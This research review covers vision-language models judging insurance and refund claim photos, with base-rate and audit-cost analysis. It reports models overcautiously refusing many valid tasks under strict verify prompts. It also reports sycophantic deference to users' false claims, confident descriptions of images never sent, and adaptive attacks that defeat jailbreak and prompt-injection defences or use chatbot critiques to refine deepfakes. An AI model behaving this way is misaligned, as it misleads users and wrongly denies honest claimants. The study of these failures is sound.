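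The models also deferred to verdicts they were given, especially if the verdict seemed to come from software. A wrong verdict turned 17% of the decision models' correct answers into errors when it came from a user, 21% when the user stated it strongly, and 29% when it came from a tool. Correct verdicts from a tool fixed 59% of the models' mistakes. An insurer that gives its model a forgery detector's output can therefore expect the model to adopt some of the detector's errors as well as its correct verdicts.

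Adding the reviews in *FraudBench* barely changed the average score, so ordinary text may do less harm than a sentence written to contradict the picture.

### A false sentence in the model's own reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A false statement can enter that reasoning if the model misreads the picture, or perhaps if it repeats a customer's account as fact. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested whether models use the picture to correct such a statement by planting one false sentence at the start of the reasoning of ten open models. In one example, a model had correctly described a cap as black, but answered that it was red after a planted sentence contradicted that description.

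The test had 3,000 questions, divided equally between everyday photographs, charts and maths problems shown as images. The researchers counted only questions that a model answered correctly both without a planted sentence and with a true one. The models got 94% of the photograph questions right when the planted sentence was neutral. When it was false, they got 50% right and gave the answer it implied 46% of the time. Even on questions that a model had answered with more than 99% certainty, it gave the correct answer after a false sentence only 47.5% of the time on average.

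Lyu and colleagues then replaced each photograph with a written description that contained the same fact. The table shows how often some of the models corrected the false sentence.

| Model | Evidence as a photograph | Evidence as text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 95% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20% | 88% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 16% | 61% |
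| Average of all ten | 50% | 86% |

Nine of the ten models did better with text. Measurements of their attention showed that the models still processed the picture and gave extra weight to the object in question, but their answers rarely challenged the sentence.

Models corrected more mistakes on charts (69%) and maths problems (78%) than on photographs. The researchers point out that a false number on a chart clashes with the printed figures, while a wrong colour in a photograph is as plausible as the right one. Damage is probably more like colour, since a cracked phone is as plausible as an intact one.

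These results don't apply directly to a customer's message, because the planted sentence appeared to be the model's own thought. When Lyu and colleagues put the same sentence in the user's message instead, Kimi's recovery rate rose from 17% to 64%, but the rate for Gemma, which had been the best at checking its own reasoning, fell from 84% to 37%.

### A confident customer

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the evidence. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Talked Out of the Truth* with questions about clocks, medical images of tissue, maths diagrams and social stereotypes. They repeated questions that a model had answered correctly, adding a message from the user that supported a wrong answer.

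Simply stating the wrong answer was the most effective way to mislead four of the five models. It changed 31% of the correct answers from Gemini 3 Flash, 53% from Grok 4.2, 60% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 67% from Mistral Small 4 and 79% from GPT-5.4 mini. Stressing the user's confidence was much less effective on most models, and changed only 18% of GPT-5.4 mini's answers. Dishonest customers therefore don't need special persuasive skill, because an ordinary claim like "the screen was cracked when it arrived" already takes the most effective form.

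Sycophancy was most common on the medical images, where it affected the reasoning in 64% of cases, and least common on the questions about stereotypes, at 16%. Islam and colleagues suggest that a model's reasoning can more easily override a subtle visual judgement. Telling a crack from a reflection is that kind of judgement.

An older style of test gives a similar result. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) reports that misleading text cut models' performance by more than 48% on average after one round of persuasion.

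Agreeing with the user is often reasonable, because customers usually know more about their phones than a photograph shows. The users in these tests had no money at stake. An insurer could tell its model that the sender gains if the model makes a mistake, but that might make it suspicious of even honest customers.

### Answers about pictures nobody sent

The insurer can also mislead the model by asking a question that presupposes too much. "How deep is the water in this kitchen?" presupposes water, a kitchen and a picture. If the upload failed, a careful model would report that it had received no picture.

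Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models such questions without supplying images. Versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all confidently described the missing pictures more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind researchers often use in tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details included number plates and expiry dates. The paper calls these descriptions mirages.

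Mirages also cast doubt on test scores. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six widely used tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. A high score on a public test is therefore weak evidence that a model will check a photograph.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to how developers train models. In training, a model tries to predict an answer A from a question Q and a picture V, and receives a penalty, called the loss, for poor predictions. They prove that the best model that ignores pictures has a higher average loss than the best model that uses them by exactly

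H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H measures uncertainty about the answer, first given the question alone, then given both the question and the picture. If most answers can be guessed from the question, the difference between the two is small, and training does little to stop a model from ignoring the picture.

This could affect an insurer that trains a model on its own past decisions. The uncertainty about a verdict could be as high as 1 bit if the insurer accepted half of its claims, but is at most 0.47 bits if it accepted 90%. At 90%, even a picture that settled every case could therefore reduce the loss by less than half of the maximum possible at 50%.

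Training data also rarely include missing or mismatched pictures, so models don't learn to decline to answer. To add such examples, Ahmed and colleagues paired each question with the right picture, a blank one, a wrong picture of the same kind and a wrong picture of a different kind. They trained ten open models to decline in the last three cases, and trained some models more than once, for 15 training runs in all.

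The models answered as if the picture were valid in 45% to 88% of the tests with blank or wrong pictures before training, and in 3% to 18% afterwards. Both ranges are probably too high, because the software that scored the answers counted more such cases than human reviewers did.

Training also made the models refuse more valid pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 2.6% of them before training and between 3.5% and 25% after, across four training runs. One run of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate of all, 3%, but refused 44% of valid pictures.

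Wrong pictures of the same kind remained the hardest. On average, training reduced Qwen's mirage rate from 74% to 0.4% on blank pictures and from 24% to 3.5% on pictures of a different kind, but only from 38% to 24% on pictures of the same kind. People found these difficult too. Two reviewers disagreed about 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 blank pictures. The picture of the cousin's kitchen is harder still, because it does show what the insurer is asking about.

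*Mirage Probes* (2026) identifies mirages by comparing a model's answers with and without the image. An insurer can check its own system for this problem in the same way, by running a sample of old claims without their photographs. If most verdicts stay the same, the photographs are contributing little to them.

### Documents that don't fit the question

An employee could submit a receipt for £48 and ask how much of the £98 is refundable. The model should point out that the receipt is for £48, not £98. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 15 vision-language models on 1,600 tasks with similar flaws. In some, the user's message contradicted the document or mentioned something that wasn't in it. In others, the necessary text was blurred, covered or missing.

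Without any instruction to check, models usually just answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed 50% of the flaws, the most of any model, while GPT-5 noticed 15%. Models were better at recognising the wrong kind of document than at noticing covered text or missing information. A dishonest submitter can exploit this weakness by cropping a document, just as the homeowner can crop a photograph.

### Do better prompts solve the problem?

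The insurer could simply tell the model to check. Zhou and colleagues compared three approaches: giving no extra instruction, telling the model to verify every task before answering, and telling it to verify if needed. They also included 200 valid tasks to see how often the models refused them. The first figure in each table cell is the share of flawed tasks that the model noticed, and the second is the share of valid tasks that it refused.

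| Model | No instruction | Always verify | Verify if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.4% / 17.0% | 61.5% / 79.5% | 81.3% / 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (thinking) | 23.9% / 4.5% | 87.8% / 60.0% | 77.7% / 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% / 0.5% | 81.3% / 15.5% | 61.3% / 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 28.2% / 0.5% | 85.6% / 12.5% | 66.6% / 2.0% |

Both instructions helped a great deal. But under the stricter one, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more of the valid tasks than of the flawed ones. It identified the actual flaw in only 7% of the flawed tasks, so most of its refusals would have given a customer the wrong reason. The milder instruction was clearly better for the two Gemini models. Under it, GPT-4o and Qwen noticed fewer flaws but also wrongly refused fewer valid tasks, so the choice for them depends on whether missed flaws or false refusals are worse.

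**A neutral question** leaves out the customer's story, at least at first. Lai and Huang (2026) tested this in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* with 499 pictures of scenes that defy common sense, each paired with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect. In their main method, the model first describes the picture without receiving the sentence, then answers after receiving both the description and the sentence. The table shows the share of correct answers.

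| Method | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi-K2.5 | Qwen3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 26.3% | 8.6% | 36.1% | 56.2% |
| Picture and false sentence together | 7.9% | 52.3% | 49.3% | 77.8% |
| Together, with a strong instruction to trust the picture | 50.5% | 71.3% | 68.3% | 76.0% |
| Two steps, sentence included from the start | 63.7% | 71.7% | 64.0% | 64.5% |
| Two steps, sentence withheld at first | 84.2% | 79.9% | 58.8% | 68.0% |

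Withholding the sentence made a large difference to GPT-5.1, but Kimi did better with a strong instruction, and Qwen did best with everything at once. Three of these four models did better with even a false sentence than with none, perhaps because it hinted at which part of the picture mattered.

The wording of the false sentence also mattered. In the main test, where Gemini wrote the sentences, GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% when given the picture and sentence together. When GPT-4o wrote new sentences for 100 of the pictures, it scored 68%. An insurer can't choose how its customers write, so it should test a prompt on many styles of message before relying on it.

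**A request for disconfirming evidence** would ask the model what in the picture counts against the claim. The closest published tests use a general reminder to check. Li and colleagues told the decision models to consult the image first, which cut the error rate from 26% to 20%. The reminder helped mainly when the model could already recognise the added statement as false. When the model believed the statement even on its own, the error rate fell only from 55% to 52%.

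Lyu and colleagues added a sentence to each model's reasoning saying that it would check the statement against the image. All ten models then corrected a larger share of false statements about photographs, with gains of 2 to 15 percentage points. On charts, however, Qwen3.6-35B's correction rate fell by 14.5 points, and its accuracy after true statements fell from 100% to 80%. Further training on examples of successful correction worked better. InternVL3.5-8B then corrected 88% of false statements, up from 61%, and kept more than 93% of its accuracy on true ones.

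**Permission to answer "cannot tell"** is the most relevant to the cousin's kitchen, where that is the right answer. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Telling the model to abstain when the picture didn't support an answer cut mirages from 45% to 7%, but the model also refused 38% of valid pictures. Having it first decide whether the picture supported the question cut mirages to under 1% but raised refusals of valid pictures to 71%. Telling it to answer directly doubled the mirage rate to 90%, so a shop that asks for a one-word verdict to save time may be getting more mirages.

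Prompts therefore help, but much of the gain comes from making the model more cautious with everyone. Prompts also can't add facts that the photograph lacks.

### What an outside search adds

If the picture can't settle the claim, the model might try to judge whether the homeowner's story sounds true. Neither people nor models are good at this. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people detected lies about 54% of the time. GPT-4o scored 80% on transcripts from real trials but only 56% on statements by volunteers whom researchers had told to lie or tell the truth. Two video models scored no higher than 53% on the same volunteers. These models are now old, but the human figure suggests that the task is hard.

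Outside evidence is more promising. *SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of a real aerial photograph of a flood with a false caption that places it in "City A" in 2025. A news report about flooding in City A seems to support the caption, but doesn't link this photograph to that flood. The photograph's source record disproves the caption, because it shows that Japan's mapping agency took the picture over Mabi in July 2018.

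Ni's system therefore judges separately whether the claim is true and whether there is enough evidence to decide. It also treats several copies of one report as a single source. To test the system, Ni varied the evidence for 600 posts by deleting some of it or adding irrelevant, conflicting or misleading material. When the system could decline the 20% of cases it was least sure about, it got 8.5% of the rest wrong. A comparison method that relied only on the model's confidence in its answer got 13.8% wrong.

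Finding the decisive record is often the hard part. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) describes a competition in which systems had to find evidence about claims that included pictures, then label each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting". A verdict earned points only if the evidence behind it was good enough. The organisers' basic system scored 0.114 out of 1, and the winner scored 0.546.

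The system in *Take It All* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) came second with a score of 0.537 and took about six minutes per claim. On the development set, it chose the right verdict 90% of the time, but its score fell to 45% when the evidence also had to be adequate. The 90% is less impressive given that 95% of the claims in the training set were false. The system recognised only one in six of the claims that lacked enough evidence, although, judging by the published fractions, there were only about six such claims. Most insurance claims are true, so a system that tends to answer "refuted" would do badly on them.

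Searching by picture alone was the least useful part of the system Upravitelev and colleagues tested. Removing it barely changed performance, while removing either of the searches that used text caused a sharp drop. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) reported a similar result for misleading videos. Google Lens, a reverse image search, found the originals of 26% of them, while repeated text searches for the people, places and events involved found up to 60%.

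More pictures don't necessarily help either. In *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026), four models checked written claims against text evidence. All four became slightly less accurate when they also received a relevant picture chosen by fact-checkers. Accuracy fell further when software chose the pictures, from 50% to 41% for Llama 3.2. The researchers found that a picture was necessary only when it contained information the text lacked. Many pictures only repeated the text or were portraits of people involved.

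A web search would catch a homeowner who copied the photo of the flooded kitchen from a news site. It would miss the cousin's photo if nobody had published it, but a search of past claims might find it if the cousin had also made a claim. If neither search finds the photo, the insurer needs evidence that the flood happened at this address, such as a plumber's invoice or a visit to the house.

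## What changes when the submitter can keep trying?

An insurer that refuses the photograph of the cousin's kitchen may get a more convincing one the next day. Most published detection rates come from fixed test sets, where researchers collect the fakes first and the model judges each one once. A real submitter can make several versions, learn from the answers and send only the one most likely to pass.

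### Twenty tries against a good auditor

Suppose each fake has a probability p of getting past the auditor, and the tries are independent. The chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An auditor that stops 95% of fakes lets each one through with probability p = 0.05. The chance that at least one gets through is 23% after five tries, 64% after 20 and 95% after 60. The same auditor would still score 95% on a fixed test.

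If the submitter practices on a public model first, the insurer receives only one picture, from an account with no history of refusals. How much this practice helps depends on how often the public model and the insurer's model make the same mistakes.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can lower or raise the chance that a submitter eventually passes. Suppose the 5% is an average over ten submitters, one of whom passes half the time while the other nine never pass. After 20 tries each, only about 10% of them will have succeeded. But if a submitter learns from each refusal and the chance of passing rises from 5% by one percentage point per try, at least one of 20 tries will succeed 96% of the time. Repetition helped in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where eight versions of a command nearly closed the gap between text and images on one model.

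The best evidence that fixed tests overstate security comes from defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences using attacks designed around each one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some defences that rarely failed on 420 fixed cases failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive attacks. The 50% figure comes from 40 cases that were already vulnerable, so it exaggerates the difference.

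Fixed tests can also favour the defence that is weaker against adaptive attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods for defending GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. The method that did better on fixed attacks let through 57% of adaptive ones, while the other let through 37%.

### Fees, limits and penalties

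Charging a fee for each attempt can discourage people from trying repeatedly. If a false claim is worth €100 and passes 5% of the time, each attempt is worth €5 on average, so a fee above €5 would make trying unprofitable. But honest customers would have to pay the fee too, which is hard to justify when they are requesting a refund.

A limit of three tries per account cuts the chance of success from 64% to 14%. But someone with seven accounts gets 21 tries, which raises the chance to 66%.

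Even a small penalty for each failed try could make repeated attempts unprofitable. At the same 5% pass rate, losing €5.27 after every refusal would, on average, outweigh the occasional €100 gain. But some refused customers are honest, and proving fraud can cost a merchant more than a small order is worth. None of these measures affects private rehearsals, which require only the submitter's time and perhaps a fee for using a model.

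### What each answer gives away

A submitter learns little from a plain yes or no, on average at most one bit of information, and only 0.29 bits if 95% of the answers are refusals. They learn more from a score, because they can see that a change helped even when the picture still failed.

With enough feedback, software can learn from an auditor's mistakes. *SPARED* (2026) uses this to improve a detector. An image editor alters real photographs and earns a reward when the detector misjudges either the edited picture or the original. The editor must make the requested edit to earn the reward, since otherwise it could succeed by leaving the photograph unchanged. *SPARED* retrains the detector on the results each round, so the editor has to find new weaknesses. A customer sending pictures to a shop would get far less feedback than this editor gets in training.

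A submitter can learn the most from written reasons. In *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that can both judge and edit images of faces. When a chatbot called a face fake, it often named specific flaws and where they were, and those criticisms could then guide a revision. The revised images got past leading detectors, and commercial face-recognition services still matched them to the same person. Commercial chatbots were a bigger risk than open models, partly because people without technical skills could use them.

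Flaws may be easier to name in images of faces than in images of cracked phones. But the result suggests a shop can't solve the problem just by keeping its reasons secret, because the submitter can ask a different chatbot what looks wrong.

### Explaining a refusal to an honest customer

An honest customer whose photograph fails needs to know why, so they can send a better one or dispute the decision, but a dishonest customer can use the same explanation to improve a fake.

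Computer scientists study this conflict under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes a school that learns that the number of books in a child's home predicts success. If the school uses this in admissions, parents can buy an attic full of books nobody reads. Yet people affected by such rules have good reasons to want them published, and regulators sometimes require it.

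Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that some information will leak over time, and *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) notes that people try to work out a hidden rule and then exploit what they learn.

Hiding the rule can even increase the decision-maker's mistakes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) prove this in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* for a model in which people guess the current rule from past ones. People who know the rule and can't meet it have no reason to change their data, but they may change it if they have to guess the rule and guess wrong. In some cases, hiding the rule multiplies the number of mistakes by 1 / (1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old rules, so a γ of 0.9 means ten times as many mistakes.

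This is a worst case, and the model differs from a refund desk in two ways. People in the model know the past rules, while customers know only past outcomes. The decision-maker in the model also learns the truth after every decision, but a shop that pays a false claim usually doesn't find out.

*Margin-distancing for safe model explanation* (2022) proposes a compromise, which is to explain the clear cases but not those near the boundary between acceptance and refusal. This makes the boundary harder to find, but an honest person with a borderline photograph probably needs the explanation most.

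The content of the explanation matters too. A forger can learn what to fix from "The shadow under the crack looks wrong." "This serial number isn't the one we shipped" is more useful to an honest customer, who may have photographed the wrong phone, and less useful to a forger, who can't change the shop's shipping record. If the shop revealed the right number, a forger could edit it into the next picture, so the shop should say only that the numbers don't match.

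### Random checks and paid verification

Economists and mathematicians have long studied how to discourage cheating without checking everyone. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) analysed the problem of an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events, such as possible nuclear tests. This became known as the inspection game. *On the Inspection Game* (Ferguson and Melolidakis) describes it as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The smuggler could avoid a predictable inspector by crossing on the other days, so the inspector does better by choosing days at random.

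*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes a version of this game in which the smuggler can try repeatedly and keeps the gains from earlier crossings, but the game ends if the inspector catches one. With four days, one inspection and a fine equal to the value of one load, the formulas give the smuggler an average gain of 0.6 loads if only one crossing is possible and 1.2 loads if several are. The inspector's best plan is the same in both cases and starts with a one-in-five chance of inspecting on the first day. If the inspector can commit to the plan in advance, the smuggler does best to obey the law as long as an inspection remains.

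The second idea, costly state verification, comes from *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979). Only the customer knows the size of a loss, but the insurer can learn it if someone pays to verify it. Under the best fixed rule, customers bear small losses themselves, as with a deductible, and every claim for a larger loss is verified. Townsend then gives an example in which verifying only some claims, chosen at random, does better, because the threat of verification keeps customers honest and fewer checks cost less.

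### How often would an insurer have to check?

Let G be the payout on a false claim and F the fine if the insurer exposes it. The insurer audits a share q of claims, and an audit exposes a false claim with probability d. The claimant's average gain is then G − q × d × (G + F), so cheating doesn't pay when

q > G / (d × (G + F))

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) makes the same comparison but includes the cost of making the fake. A higher cost should lower the necessary audit rate, although the published inequality gives the cost term the opposite sign. With an image generator, the cost is close to zero anyway.

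*Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) gives figures from a large European car insurer. The average claim cost €1,284, an audit cost €280, and about 8% of claims were fraudulent. If the fine equals the claim and every audit finds the truth, the insurer has to audit just over half of all claims (1,284 / 2,568). The table shows the minimum audit rate for other fines and for less reliable audits.

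| Fine | Audit always exposes fraud | Audit exposes 80% | Audit exposes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Not possible | Not possible |
| Equal to the claim | 50% | 63% | Not possible |
| Four times the claim | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Nine times the claim | 10% | 13% | 25% |

Governments can impose fines on this scale. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) cites Chinese export penalties of five to ten times the illegal turnover. An insurer usually can't impose such fines, though it may be able to cancel the customer's policy.

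Auditing half of all claims at random would cost €140 per claim received. Fraud costs only about €103 per claim (8% of €1,284), so the insurer would lose money. Dionne and colleagues instead recommend auditing every claim with enough warning signs. By their estimate, the insurer would audit 9% of claims, including 67% of the fraudulent ones and 4% of the honest ones. It would save €21 million on a total of €642 million, even if nobody stopped cheating as a result. Although the insurer doesn't choose claims at random, its audits seem random to customers who can't predict which warning signs their claims will show.

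The insurer also has to keep auditing when the average audit costs more than it immediately saves. At 8% fraud, a random audit costs €280 and saves €103 on average, so a manager who judged each audit by its immediate return would stop. *The Impact of Insurance Fraud Detection Systems* (Schiller, 2003) shows that if customers know the insurer decides this way, fraud rises until an audit just pays for itself. With these figures, that happens when 22% of claims are false (280 / 1,284). Actual fraud was lower, presumably because many customers wouldn't cheat even if it paid.

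Harsher fines don't solve this problem. In the simple inspection game in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), the crime rate depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards. A higher fine leads the inspector to check less often, and crime stays the same. It would reduce crime only if the inspector were committed to a fixed rate of checks. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) lists this commitment among its conditions for honest reporting, along with collectible fines and reliable verification.

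### When the audit doesn't reveal the truth

Townsend, Dionne and Schiller all assume that an audit reveals the truth. A visit to the kitchen comes fairly close. The visitor can see whether the floor is wet, but not whether the owner left the tap running on purpose. Having a vision-language model check the photograph again is much less reliable.

In *FraudBench*, Gemini 3 Flash detected 36.6% of the fakes. If the insurer used it to check every claim and set the fine equal to the claim, a false claim would still earn €344 on average. The fine would have to exceed €2,224 to make cheating unprofitable. If the claimant used GPT Image 2, the detection rate would fall to 15.8% and the necessary fine would rise to about €6,840.

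The model is more useful for choosing which claims a person should visit. But Schiller notes that auditing flagged claims alone is enough only if the software flags a large enough share of the false ones. With a fine equal to the claim, it must flag half of them, and Gemini 3 Flash flags fewer. The insurer would therefore also need to visit about 21% of the unflagged claims, chosen at random. If this stopped all fraud, it would visit 23% of all claims at a cost of €63 per claim received, which is much cheaper than visiting half of them.

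Most of that saving disappears if claimants choose the generator that the model detects least often. To deter someone using GPT Image 2, the insurer would have to visit 42% of claims, at a cost of €117 per claim received, which is more than the fraud costs. These figures combine car claims with a test on product photographs, so they illustrate the method and don't predict any company's costs. Still, such a calculation should use the detection rate for the hardest generator, not the average.

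More auditing can do harm when audits sometimes accuse honest people. Das and colleagues prove that higher penalties can never hurt the auditing party or overall welfare, but in their model only people who misreport pay them. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) allows for false accusations and finds that society does best with just enough auditing to deter cheating, because any more harms honest people without preventing more fraud.

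They also find that a company that doesn't bear the cost of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, which is cheaper. Society does better achieving the same deterrence with more checks and milder penalties. In the table, for example, a fine of nine times the claim allows the insurer to do one fifth as many audits as a fine equal to the claim. But an honest customer whom it wrongly accuses loses ten times the claim instead of twice, counting the refused payout.

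### One forgery, many companies

Suppose 20 insurers each have an auditor that stops 95% of fakes, and a fraudster sends one untested fake to all of them. On average, one insurer pays, whether they use 20 unrelated models or the same one. But if they share both the model and its settings, the fake either passes everywhere or fails everywhere.

Sharing a model is much riskier when fraudsters can rehearse. If 20 insurers use the same model, a fraudster who has found a fake that passes at one can expect payouts from all 20. If their models are unrelated, the same fake would earn about two payouts, one from the first insurer and an average of 0.95 from the other 19 combined.

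Models from different vendors may still make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' altered pictures fooled models from several companies, and the four models that Tan and colleagues tested often missed the same fakes. Both experiments tested the models alone, and insurers that use different instructions, image sizes and purchase records should share fewer mistakes.

Competition also pushes insurers towards shared systems. A detection system has fixed costs, and Schiller shows that insurers competing on price may be unable to recover them on their own. An outside supplier can spread those costs over many customers. It could also notice the same forgery being sent to 20 insurers, provided they let it compare their claims.

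## What do the error rates mean for honest claimants and for payouts?

An insurer that buys a detection system still has to decide what to do with the claims the system flags. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive, each with one photograph, and 2% of the photographs are fake. The 2% is an assumption. Suppose also that the 200 fakes come with false claims and the other 9,800 photographs come with true ones.

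In *FraudBench*, Yan and colleagues tested vision-language models on a mix of real and generated damage. On average, the models caught 19.7% of the generated damage and passed 94.7% of the real damage. At those rates, a model would catch about 39 of the 200 fakes (200 × 0.197) and wrongly flag about 519 of the 9,800 honest claimants (9,800 × 0.053), so about 7% of its flags would be right.

| | Fakes caught, of 200 | Honest claimants flagged, of 9,800 | Share of flags that are right |
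|---|---|---|---|
| Average model | 39 | 519 | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 | 176 | 29% |
| ForgeLens, best specialised detector | 170 | 421 | 29% |
| Human participants | 116 | 2,029 | 5% |

ForgeLens catches most of the fakes but still flags more than two honest claimants for each dishonest one.

The false-flag rate varied widely between models. Three of the 11 (Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3.6-35B and QVQ-Max) produced 85% of the false flags. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus flagged none of the 1,012 genuine photographs, but it also caught only 9% of the fakes. Its result is statistically compatible with a false-flag rate of up to about 0.3%, or 29 honest claimants in this example. The four models that Tan and colleagues tested also produced no false flags, but on only 200 real photographs, which is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%, or 147 honest claimants.

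Dishonest claimants can make the results much worse by choosing which image generator they use. If all 200 used Grok Imagine, ForgeLens would catch only 32 of them and still flag 421 honest people. Just 7% of the people it flagged would be dishonest, no better than the average model.

### If fakes were rarer or more common

With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and g for the genuine-pass rate, the share of flags that are right is

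b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × (1 − g))

The table shows how this share changes with the base rate.

| Base rate | Average model | Gemini 3 Flash | ForgeLens | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.7% | 4% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 7% | 29% | 29% | 5% |
| 9% | 27% | 67% | 66% | 22% |
| 20% | 48% | 84% | 83% | 41% |

The 9% is the share of US retail returns that were fraudulent in 2025, according to Practical Ecommerce. It covers every kind of return fraud, so the share of refund claims with faked photographs could be very different.

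An insurer therefore can't tell from a detector's test results alone how often the detector's flags will be right. The insurer also needs its own base rate of fakes, which it could estimate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of claims. The estimate would be rough, because a sample of 500 would contain only about ten fakes at a base rate of 2%.

The insurer can also run the detector only on claims that look suspicious for other reasons, such as a policy bought the week before. If 20% of those claims are false, and the detector's errors are independent of the other warning signs, 83% of ForgeLens's flags will be right instead of 29%. However, the detector will not examine the fakes in ordinary-looking claims.

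### What does each mistake cost?

Let P be the cost of paying a false claim, A the cost of wrongly refusing an honest one, and R the cost of a manual review. If every flag triggers a refusal, the expected cost per claim is

b × (1 − d) × P + (1 − b) × (1 − g) × A

If every flag triggers a review instead, and the review always finds the truth, the expected cost is

b × (1 − d) × P + [b × d + (1 − b) × (1 − g)] × R

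The first term, payouts on missed fakes, is the same in both. Reviewing replaces the cost of false accusations with the cost of checking every flagged claim.

The European car insurer in the previous section paid €1,284 on an average claim and €280 for an audit. At that average, 200 fake claims would cost about €257,000 if nobody checked them. The next table combines the insurer's figures with the *FraudBench* error rates, so it illustrates the method and doesn't forecast any insurer's costs.

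| | Saved on fakes, if reviews are always right | Cost of reviewing all flags | Withheld from honest claimants, if flags trigger refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model | €51,000 | €156,000 | €667,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | €94,000 | €70,000 | €226,000 |
| ForgeLens | €218,000 | €166,000 | €541,000 |
| Human participants | €149,000 | €600,000 | €2.6 million |

Reviewing flags saves money only if the share of them that are correct exceeds R / P, which is 22% here. ForgeLens and Gemini 3 Flash exceed this threshold, but the average model does not. Reviewing the average model's flags would be worth at most €91 per flag, which may be enough for a video call but not for a visit. For a €20 refund, the limit would be €1.41.

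The last column shows why A is easy to underestimate. An insurer that refused every claim the average model flagged would keep €667,000 it owed to honest customers, 13 times what it would save on fakes. Both sums would look like savings in its accounts unless the customers complained, so a fair calculation has to include the customers' losses as well as the company's.

The cost of a false payment can also fall on someone other than the company that sets the threshold. In Chinese e-commerce, according to Zhang and colleagues, merchants absorb the losses from refund-only policies and can't opt out of them. A platform that counted only its own costs would therefore approve too many false claims.

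### Choosing a threshold

Many detectors produce a score rather than a plain yes or no. Let p be the probability that a claim with a given score is false. Paying the claim then costs p × P on average, refusing it costs (1 − p) × A, and reviewing it costs R. As long as reviews are cheap enough to be worth using at all, the cheapest policy is to

- pay if p is below R / P;
- refuse if p is above 1 − R / A;
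- review everything in between.

Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the insurer €5,000, an invented figure that covers the unpaid claim, the complaint and the lost customer. The insurer should then pay if p is below 22%, refuse if it is above 94%, and review the rest. Cheaper reviews would lower the first threshold and raise the second. A higher cost of wrongful refusal would raise only the refusal threshold, and a larger payout would lower only the review threshold. Aviva's suspect claims averaged about £12,700 in 2025, and for a claim that size, a £250 review is worth doing even if only one flag in 50 is correct.

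If the insurer can't review anything, it should refuse a claim when p is above A / (A + P), or 80% with these figures. At a base rate of 2%, a score would have to be about 190 times as common among fakes as among genuine photographs to justify a refusal. A flag from ForgeLens, the best detector in *FraudBench*, is only about 20 times as common among fakes, so an insurer without reviewers would do better here to pay the flagged claims than to refuse them automatically.

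### A second look or a refusal?

An honest claimant loses some time if a flag triggers a second look, but if it triggers a refusal, they lose the payout and may have to fight to get it back. In one Australian dispute, for example, the insurer QBE doubted a company's account of a car accident, partly because the company's director had given contradictory times. *AFCA lets insurer put brake on claim, but overturns fraud finding* reports that the ombudsman let QBE pause the claim until it received more information, but found the fraud allegation unproven.

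The second look has to bring in evidence that the detector didn't have, for example from a serial number, a visit or a call to the repairer. If the reviewers only looked at the same photograph again, performed like the *FraudBench* participants, and made errors unrelated to the detector's, they would correctly reject 98 fakes and wrongly reject 87 honest claims among those that ForgeLens flagged, so nearly half of the refusals would still be mistakes.

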